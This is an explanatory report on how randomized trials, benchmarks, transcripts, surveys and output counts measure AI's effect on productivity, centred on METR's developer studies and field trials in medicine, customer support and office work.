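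Some of the unresolved explanations would change what the result means. AI might make work slower but less tiring, in which case developers could reasonably prefer it, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial. Developers might also have been distracted while waiting for the AI. Ruby, a participant, writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the slowdown is plausible for those tasks and models. Ruby recalls often looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though much less during the study.

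The evidence for any one of these explanations is weak. Each comparison uses only part of an already small trial, and Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative.

### The main criticisms

Sixteen developers can't represent a whole profession, and METR doesn't claim that they do. Even within this group, METR estimates that only three-quarters slowed down when using AI. The developers may also have been unusually willing to work without AI on half their tasks. METR considered this possibility at the time, and it became a serious problem in a follow-up experiment, when many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI (METR, 2026).

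Critics also pointed out that the developers had little practice with the main tool, Cursor, which only 44% had used before. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. There is less evidence on longer practice, because only two developers reported more than 50 hours on Cursor, too few to show whether a year of practice would have helped. The first worked faster with AI. The second reported more than 100 hours after publication, correcting an earlier answer, and including that person changes the estimate for this group from a 25% speed-up to roughly zero.

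Becker and colleagues correctly point out that the developers in their trial were unusually familiar with the code. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and they described it as most useful on unfamiliar ones. The result still holds for work on familiar code, but a company whose programmers often start new projects should have expected a different result, even in 2025.

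The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) objects to calling METR's study a randomized controlled trial, since it had no separate control group and all 16 developers worked under both conditions. Recht's more important point is that the developers chose the order of their tasks. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was. The time for one task could also depend on the tasks before it, but METR's confidence interval treats task times as independent.

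METR heard no reports of developers ordering their tasks this way but can't rule it out. It recalculated the interval by several methods, most of which gave similar results. One method, which allows for the small number of developers as well as tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the original interval starts at only 2%, the wider one leaves real doubt about whether AI slowed developers down in general. The data are much harder to reconcile with the 38% reduction the experts had predicted. Recht also asked METR to release the data, and METR (2025) has published both data and code.

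### Report the result with its limits attached

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result, with slots for the people, the treatment, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect. In this template, METR's result would be roughly that, for experienced developers on mature projects they knew well, permission to use AI tools in early 2025 lengthened tasks by 19% (2% to 39%), compared with working without generative AI. If a claim doesn't fit the template, the researchers have probably left something out or gone beyond their evidence.

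Even a report that includes every caveat can lead to a headline that AI makes programmers slower. METR (2025) tries to prevent this by describing its result accurately at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. It also lists claims that its evidence does not support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers.

AI developers often report few details of their own uplift studies. A practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that readers often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a complex project. When there are good security reasons to withhold details of a dangerous task, researchers can publish a summary and give the full protocol to a smaller group of reviewers.

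### Whether trials can afford a stricter threshold

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. Many fields treat a result below 0.05 as significant. The guidelines set the threshold at 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could misdirect a young field and the decisions based on its research. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would be significant at the usual threshold but not at the stricter one.

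A stricter significance threshold requires a larger sample. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. At that power, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the required sample by about 1.7. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely size is unknown. A trial with two equal groups would then need roughly 330 to 590 people, compared with 200 to 350 at the usual threshold. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, which is too few for either threshold.

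METR's trial cost about $74,000 in developers' pay, for 246 tasks at two hours each and $150 an hour. For an 80% chance of detecting a true slowdown of 19%, METR would have needed about 400 tasks ($120,000) at a significance threshold of 0.05, or about 670 ($200,000) at 0.005. An AI company or a government could easily afford the extra $80,000, but recruiting enough developers would be harder. At METR's average of about 15 tasks each, 670 tasks require about 44 developers, and METR's recruitment drew 51 expressions of interest and only about 20 suitable candidates. A longer trial would let the same developers do more tasks, but the models might change in the meantime.

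If the sample can't grow, a stricter significance threshold means missing more real effects. With METR's 246 tasks, the chance of detecting a true 19% slowdown is about 60% at a threshold of 0.05 and only 27% at 0.005. The stricter threshold may be acceptable for a broad claim about productivity, but it is a poor choice for a misuse study, such as a laboratory trial with novices, where overlooking a real increase in danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But the guidelines treat p-values as degrees of evidence and allow looser thresholds for replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

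*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal significance tests for uplift studies in favor of detailed descriptions of how AI changes people's work. Such descriptions can explain why an effect occurs, as METR's recordings and interviews did. But they can't replace the randomized comparison, since METR's developers would have said the tool saved them time when it hadn't.

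Running a second trial may be a better use of money than running one larger trial with a stricter threshold. If AI had no effect, the chance that two independent trials would both pass the 0.05 test in the same direction is about one in 800, compared with one in 200 for a single trial at 0.005. Two trials of 400 tasks would cost somewhat more than one of 670, and they would more often fail to confirm a real effect. But the second trial could use different developers, less familiar code and a newer model, which would test whether the result holds beyond the original 16 people.

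## Checking benchmark predictions against results in the field

METR compared its result with experts' forecasts, which were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Researchers can make a similar forecast from a benchmark score, but they have to make several assumptions about the work around the model. If they write these assumptions down before the trial, they can find out afterwards which were wrong.

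### Turning a score into a forecast

Suppose each clerk at the town council closes 20 letters in a seven-hour day, or one every 21 minutes (the figures are invented). Drafting takes nine of those minutes, and everything else, such as looking up records, takes 12. On a benchmark of typical letters, 80% of the assistant's drafts are usable. A clerk takes three minutes to check a draft and, if it is unusable, another nine to write the letter from scratch. Drafting with the assistant therefore averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 minutes, which saves 4.2 minutes a letter. If clerks use the assistant for only half their letters, the saving across all letters averages 2.1 minutes. Each letter then takes an average of 18.9 minutes, so a clerk should close about 22 a day (420 ÷ 18.9).

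| Usable drafts | Share of letters for which clerks use the assistant | Forecast letters per day |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 20.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 22.2 |
| 95% | 50% | 23.0 |
| 80% | 100% | 25.0 |

Raising the benchmark score by 15 points adds less than one letter a day, while getting clerks to use the assistant for every letter adds nearly three. The council's trial found a gain of two letters, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7. This result fits both forecasts that assume clerks use the assistant half the time, but not the forecast of 25 letters. If the trial had found no gain, the council could have checked the usage logs and timed a few clerks to see which assumption was wrong.

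None of the studies below started from such an explicit forecast, so the predictions given for them are what someone who had seen the models' scores might reasonably have expected.

### Medical advice for the public

Language models do very well on standardised tests of medical knowledge, so people who consult one about their symptoms might make better decisions than people who use a search engine. Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with nearly 1,300 people. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants read scenarios written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used other sources, such as web searches or their own judgement. The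 ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). The researchers also tested the models without human participants.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using one of three chatbots identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. The control group did at least as well. Models that had performed well on benchmarks did much worse when members of the public asked the questions.

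The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model sometimes gave misleading information back (Nature Asia, 2026). Small changes in wording could produce very different answers. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart.

These losses multiply. In an invented example, a chatbot names the right condition 90% of the time when it has all the important symptoms and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Users mention all the important symptoms in 40% of conversations, and when the reply includes the right condition, they pick it out two times in three. Users therefore identify the right condition in (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) × 2/3, or 36%, of conversations. A benchmark that supplies every symptom and marks the model's own answer would give this chatbot 90%.

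The participants were acting out a written scenario, whereas someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. The models are also old. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. A newer model might do better with the public if it asks better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show whether its questions are better.

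### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge. Models often outperformed physicians on medical benchmarks, so one could expect the tool to reduce mistakes and so improve patients' health.

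The evidence that the tool reduces mistakes is fairly good. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who rated visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When language models rated visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors looked larger, at 22%, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks graded by models. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

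The evidence that patients recovered better was weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

A randomized trial then measured patients' health directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They randomized clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had learned something from the tool would use it with the next patient. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

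Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment may reverse the direction of the difference because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the control patients. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

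The trial found no clear benefit to patients, though it can't rule one out. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That figure is plausible. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, even before accounting for many of them sharing a clinician.

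The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts and partly followed another 57%. The experts thought that clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases. A benchmark might have predicted the quality of the advice, but not how often clinicians would act on it.

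Even perfect advice could have improved the main outcome only slightly, because treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already had regular audits and relatively high standards, so the same tool might help more in a weaker clinic. The trial found smaller benefits in the clinicians' own work. Clinicians with AI had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents a patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

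Penda's experience also shows how much a model's usefulness depends on the product around it. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. The final version runs automatically as the clinician moves between parts of the record. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3, but Penda valued a quick answer more than the extra quality of a slower reasoning model.

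### Customer support and office work

A model that writes good replies to customers should make support staff faster. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staged rollout of an AI assistant, which let them compare agents who already had the tool with those still waiting for it. The order of the rollout wasn't random, so the estimated effect could be wrong if, for example, managers started with teams that were already improving.

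Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, but the effect varied widely. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. One explanation is that the assistant spreads the habits of good agents, who have little to learn from it. A model's benchmark score is the same whoever uses it, so a benchmark can't predict this pattern unless it also measures what workers can do without help.

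The result only partly held at another company. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved how agents interacted with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of top agents. A benchmark that rated the replies for tone and clarity would have predicted the better interactions but not the other two findings.

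Microsoft 365 Copilot can summarise emails and meetings and draft documents, so one might expect it to reduce the time office workers spend on all three. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. They randomly gave half of the workers access for six months and measured time use from the software's records.

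Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who became regular users because they had access, using it in at least half the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time the average worker had previously spent on email. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that occasional users saved no time, so it is too high if they saved some. Regular users also appeared to finish documents 5% to 25% faster.

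Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. A worker can answer email faster on their own, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. In this experiment, the median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it.

Workers at one firm used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average, and those at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted their use better than the time they had previously spent on email, meetings and documents. Differences in training and management may explain this, though Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe either. They measured time but not the value of the work, so the trial can't show whether the hours saved on email made anyone more productive. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

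### Reproducing scientific results

The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark's hardest version after finding 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On the corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. These scores suggest that an agent could do most of this work alone and save a researcher a lot of time.

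To test this, five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Two or three people attempted each paper and were randomly assigned to work with an agent or by hand. The agent was a version of GPT-5.4 that had scored 97.4% on the benchmark. Half of the 50 sessions used the agent, and every session had a three-hour limit.

Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true gain is probably larger, since five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. Here the benchmark correctly predicted the direction of the effect, which was large.

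It was less accurate about how independent the agent would be. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions (76%). In the other six, the person's help ranged from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. All 25 sessions finished in time. Part of the gap may come from harder material, since nobody had confirmed beforehand that all 20 papers could be reproduced. The people were also able to help the agent in a way that the public in the Oxford study couldn't help a chatbot. They had master's degrees in data science, and they instructed the agent to ask for help if it was still stuck after two or three attempts.

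The result is encouraging but narrow. The participants were study authors, which could have biased them, and they chose papers whose code took less than 45 minutes to run. The study measured how fast people finished but didn't verify whether their reproductions were correct. Researchers also sometimes reproduce a paper to learn about it, and they may learn less if an agent does the work.

### Why delays move to the next stage

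Other work can get stuck at the next stage, just as the council's letters could pile up waiting for a supervisor's signature. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten testable ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 20, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by 12 a month. A trial that counted ideas would show a 100% gain, while one that counted completed tests would show none. The laboratory would benefit only if AI also helped it choose better ideas to test, or if the laboratory moved people from thinking up ideas to testing them.

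The stages that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain, even when one person does all the work and nothing waits in a queue. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if AI doubles the speed of 40% of a job, the whole job becomes 1.25 times as fast. If AI did that 40% instantly, the whole job would still be only 1.67 times as fast.

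In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a net saving of just over five hours.

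These findings are all self-reported, and self-reports proved badly wrong in METR's trial. The survey also recruited scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. Without a comparison group, it can't show that AI caused the backlogs, which could also have other causes, such as the loss of a technician. A longer list of ideas is also not necessarily a better one. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering.

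Records of use are consistent with this, although they don't prove it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. If experiments limit how fast a field makes discoveries, faster reading and writing will do little to speed it up. Mathematics is in a better position, because a computer can often check a proof.

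Anyone forecasting from a benchmark should first find the stage that limits the final output. If the AI doesn't affect that stage, the best forecast is that the final output will stay roughly the same, however high the score.

### What would make benchmarks better predictors

The simplest improvement is to test the product people will use, because a score for the model alone can be a poor guide to how that product performs. In the CORE-Bench study, GPT-5.4 at one reasoning setting scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex software and 51.3% in another program.

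Benchmarks could also measure how easily a user can tell good answers from bad ones. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence predicted success no better than chance, so it wouldn't help a user decide which results to check.

A larger step is to score a person and an AI together. Testers would give the same tasks to people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, then publish all three scores. Comparing people with and without the AI gives the uplift. Comparing the AI alone with the pair shows whether people fail to use some of the AI's ability, as in the Oxford study, or correct its mistakes, as in the CORE-Bench study. The participants need to resemble the intended users, since a doctor may know which symptoms to mention to a medical chatbot when a patient doesn't.

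Such tests take longer than an ordinary benchmark but don't necessarily require much of people's time. The 50 CORE-Bench sessions took at most 150 hours of participants' time. Replacing the participants with simulated users would save those hours, but simulated conversations failed to predict the problems in the Oxford study. A developer could instead run the ordinary benchmark on every new model and the joint test on a few of them, to see whether the two scores rise together.

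Even a joint test won't show how often people will use a tool on a busy day, or whether they will follow its advice. Penda's clinicians could have done well in a test session and still ignored red alerts when patients were queuing outside. Forecasters need usage data from similar workplaces to estimate this. If researchers published a numerical forecast before each trial, they could eventually estimate how much a ten-point rise in a benchmark score usually changes real work, and in which occupations. There are still too few comparable trials to do this, though researchers have begun to compare biology benchmarks with laboratory results.

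## Measuring when people will not work without AI

A randomized trial needs people who will do some of their work without AI. METR recruited enough of them for a trial in early 2025, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down. When it began a similar experiment with newer tools that August, many developers refused to give up AI for even half their tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the new data unreliable and what METR might do instead.

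### METR's second experiment

METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. As before, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and less mature ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

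| Group | Change in time per task when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure here means faster work. The sign is easy to misread, partly because METR writes of a "speedup of -18%", which would literally be a slowdown. Domenic, a developer in the first trial, instead uses a minus sign to mean slower work, and gives that trial's interval as roughly −40% to −2%.

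Readers who get the sign right can still make too much of the number. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts claiming that METR has now found an 18% productivity boost. The figure comes from ten people, and its interval runs from a large gain to a modest loss. It is also a reduction in time per task, so if it were accurate, a developer would finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). The result for the new developers is compatible with no effect. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled everyone in the published data and found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI.

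### How withheld tasks hide the gain

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In METR's study, some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

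Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 0.95 hours each and the other 30 take 0.4 hours each. The developer doesn't want to do those 30 without AI, so they keep them out of the study, and the trial measures a saving of 5%. But all 100 tasks together take 70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.4 = 78.5 hours with AI, so the true saving is 21.5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has decided which tasks to submit.

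The error can grow as the tools improve. Suppose that a year later AI cuts 50 of the tasks to 0.2 hours each, and the developer withholds all 50. The true saving has doubled to about 42.5%, but the trial's estimate is still 5%. Someone who ran this trial every year would conclude that AI tools had stopped getting better.

METR thinks developers withheld tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, though the lower pay probably contributed. Expectations rose and pay fell between the two experiments, so comparing the experiments can't show how much each change mattered.

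Several smaller problems also affected the data. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too low. Other developers used coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, and worked on something else while they waited. They found it hard to say how long the original task had taken, and anyone who recorded the whole wait would have overstated how long the task took with AI. Some said the finished work differed depending on whether they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times didn't always measure equivalent work.

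METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the gain grew.

TFD tried to estimate how much the withheld tasks might matter. Before the random assignment, developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Tasks on which they expected to save at least an hour took 12% less time with AI, compared with 5% for the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the observed data, which raises the overall saving to 20%. These assumptions lean high, but the true saving could be higher still, because the developer who avoided submitting 20-hour tasks would have saved 90% on each of them, far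 more than anything in the sample.

### Old tasks and new tasks

Most substitutes for a trial estimate how long today's work would have taken without AI. Even an accurate estimate can mislead, because people do different work once AI makes some tasks quicker. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calls this change task substitution, and separates uplift on the tasks people did before AI from uplift on the tasks they do now.

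If AI makes coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, the overall gain for someone who spends half of an eight-hour workday coding depends on whether that half describes a day with AI or a day without it.

| Day's work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day before AI, half of it coding | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 1 + 4 = 5 hours | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times |
| A day with AI, half of it coding | 16 + 4 = 20 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times |

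Both figures can be true of the same person if coding takes up half the day both before and after AI arrives. That person now produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else. The 2.5 figure includes the extra code, valued at the hours it would have taken by hand, although the person never chose to spend those hours on it. The 1.6 figure excludes the extra code. The gain in the value of the work lies between the two. For instance, if value is the square root of the product of code and other work, it doubles.

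Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the upper figure can exceed the gain in value by any factor. One of them started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also made apps easier to build, but not enough to make them worth the trouble. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes, so the apparent saving is enormous. But this person had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that it was never worth much of their time. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks".

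METR's ordering, which puts value between the two measures of time, assumes that people choose tasks to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each. The developers in the first trial didn't know how much it helped. METR accepts that mistaken beliefs, or time spent learning a tool for later use, could even reverse the ordering.

### Reading the transcripts

Using a coding agent produces a transcript of the user's requests and the agent's actions. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, Amy Deng of METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Deng estimated the time each person spent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting each window once however many agents were running. A language model then read a shortened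 version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI. If someone was active in 18 windows, or three hours, and the model estimated 12 hours for the same work, the saving would be fourfold.

For the seven staff, the savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. Deng reads these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because most of the known errors make them too high:

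- The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's own in a check against 34 human estimates. They were typically within a factor of two to three.
- Staff are specialists who do their usual tasks faster than the generic engineer the model had to imagine.
- Someone who reads code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the time spent.
- In one person's sample of eight code changes, nearly half of the estimated time without AI was for work that the person would not otherwise have done.
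- The transcripts leave out meetings and other work on which people don't use the agent.

The bound is "soft" because the transcripts also leave out other AI tools. Someone who saves even more time with a chatbot could gain more overall than the transcripts suggest, though Deng thinks this is unlikely for these staff.

The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials randomized single tasks, so they may have missed a real advantage of running several agents together. The additional agents may instead have been doing less valuable work. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, and seven people at one organisation are too few to generalise from.

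### Asking people

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The survey tried to account for task substitution by asking about value as well as speed. One question, for example, asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median estimates of AI's effect ranged from 1.4 to 2 times on three questions about value, compared with 3 times for speed. One would expect the higher figure for speed if people were using AI for many quick, less important jobs.

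Survey answers probably overstate the gain, since developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. The median survey respondent retrospectively estimated the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, while METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to trust the survey answers. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

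The sample may be unrepresentative too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. The first trial may have made them more cautious in their estimates, perhaps too cautious.

Such a survey may be most useful for showing change over time. With the same wording for each date, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. If METR asks the same people again in 2027, it can at least compare their forecasts with what they report then.

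METR also asked what people would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but the question was hypothetical and nobody had to give up any pay. METR suggests that a future survey could make the question real by taking AI away for a month from randomly chosen respondents. This would also create a comparison group, if respondents agreed to take part.

### Counting output

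Counting output avoids asking anyone to imagine working without AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged (accepted into a project's main version) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tries to work out what this implies for a researcher's overall output.

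Kwa starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, but changing that assumption has little effect on the overall gain, which stays between about 2.7 and 2.9 times. If additional code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will move their time away from coding, and an eightfold rise in code will require a speed-up of about 23 times in one version of the model. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough.

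The share of time matters much more. Kwa uses one half because most people asked found it reasonable, but with 30% the same formula gives 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times, instead of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. Kwa roughly estimates that AI might use 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times. In a version of the model that separates important code from unimportant code, the gain is then between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that hardly matters, such as code for an attractive diagram of a project's tasks. However, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, which could make the gain look too small. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 times, and says that others at METR disagree. That estimate looks too confident for a calculation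 based on one number, because the result depends heavily on β and on the value of the new code. METR has since assessed Anthropic from the inside in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Studies of other companies suggest that the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to the finished product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared software firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from 718 firms. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the rise in completed work items was small enough to be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, and more code needed revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but the number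 of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. Counting only code in these firms would have overstated the benefit several times over, though neither study shows that Anthropic's gain is equally small.

The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, compared with 8% a year later.

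No one can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal working day, so the result is suggestive. However, Epoch AI calls it only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The models also disagreed, and for the median change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI dated the work by when people saved their code, so three days of work saved at once would look like one exceptional day. This could inflate the 8%, though it would explain the rise only if people had changed when they saved their code. The 2% also comes from just 101 days of work, about two of them exceptional.

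### Experiments people will still join

When people will not work without AI, researchers can still run a randomized trial by giving everyone a model and randomizing which one they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

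Because METR sets the task, participants cannot withhold the tasks where AI helps most. But the result then depends on which task METR chooses. Making a program faster gives an agent a clear number to improve, so the gain may be larger than it would be for vaguer research. A fixed task also leaves out what people gain by moving to different work, which lowers the estimate. The gain of 1.8 times is relative to an older model, not to working without AI. Researchers could multiply such gains across several generations of models, but only if the tasks and people stayed comparable, and a task that was demanding for an old model may be trivial for a new one.

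People may still agree to go without AI for a short job that isn't part of their normal work. In a robotics experiment called Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly assigned teams of its own employees to work with or without Claude. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks outside their usual skills, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks. AI probably helps people most on unfamiliar tasks, so the same consultants would likely have gained less on their ordinary work. The study also used much older models, and there is still little evidence of this kind for recent ones. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that nobody has good data on what people and AI can do together.

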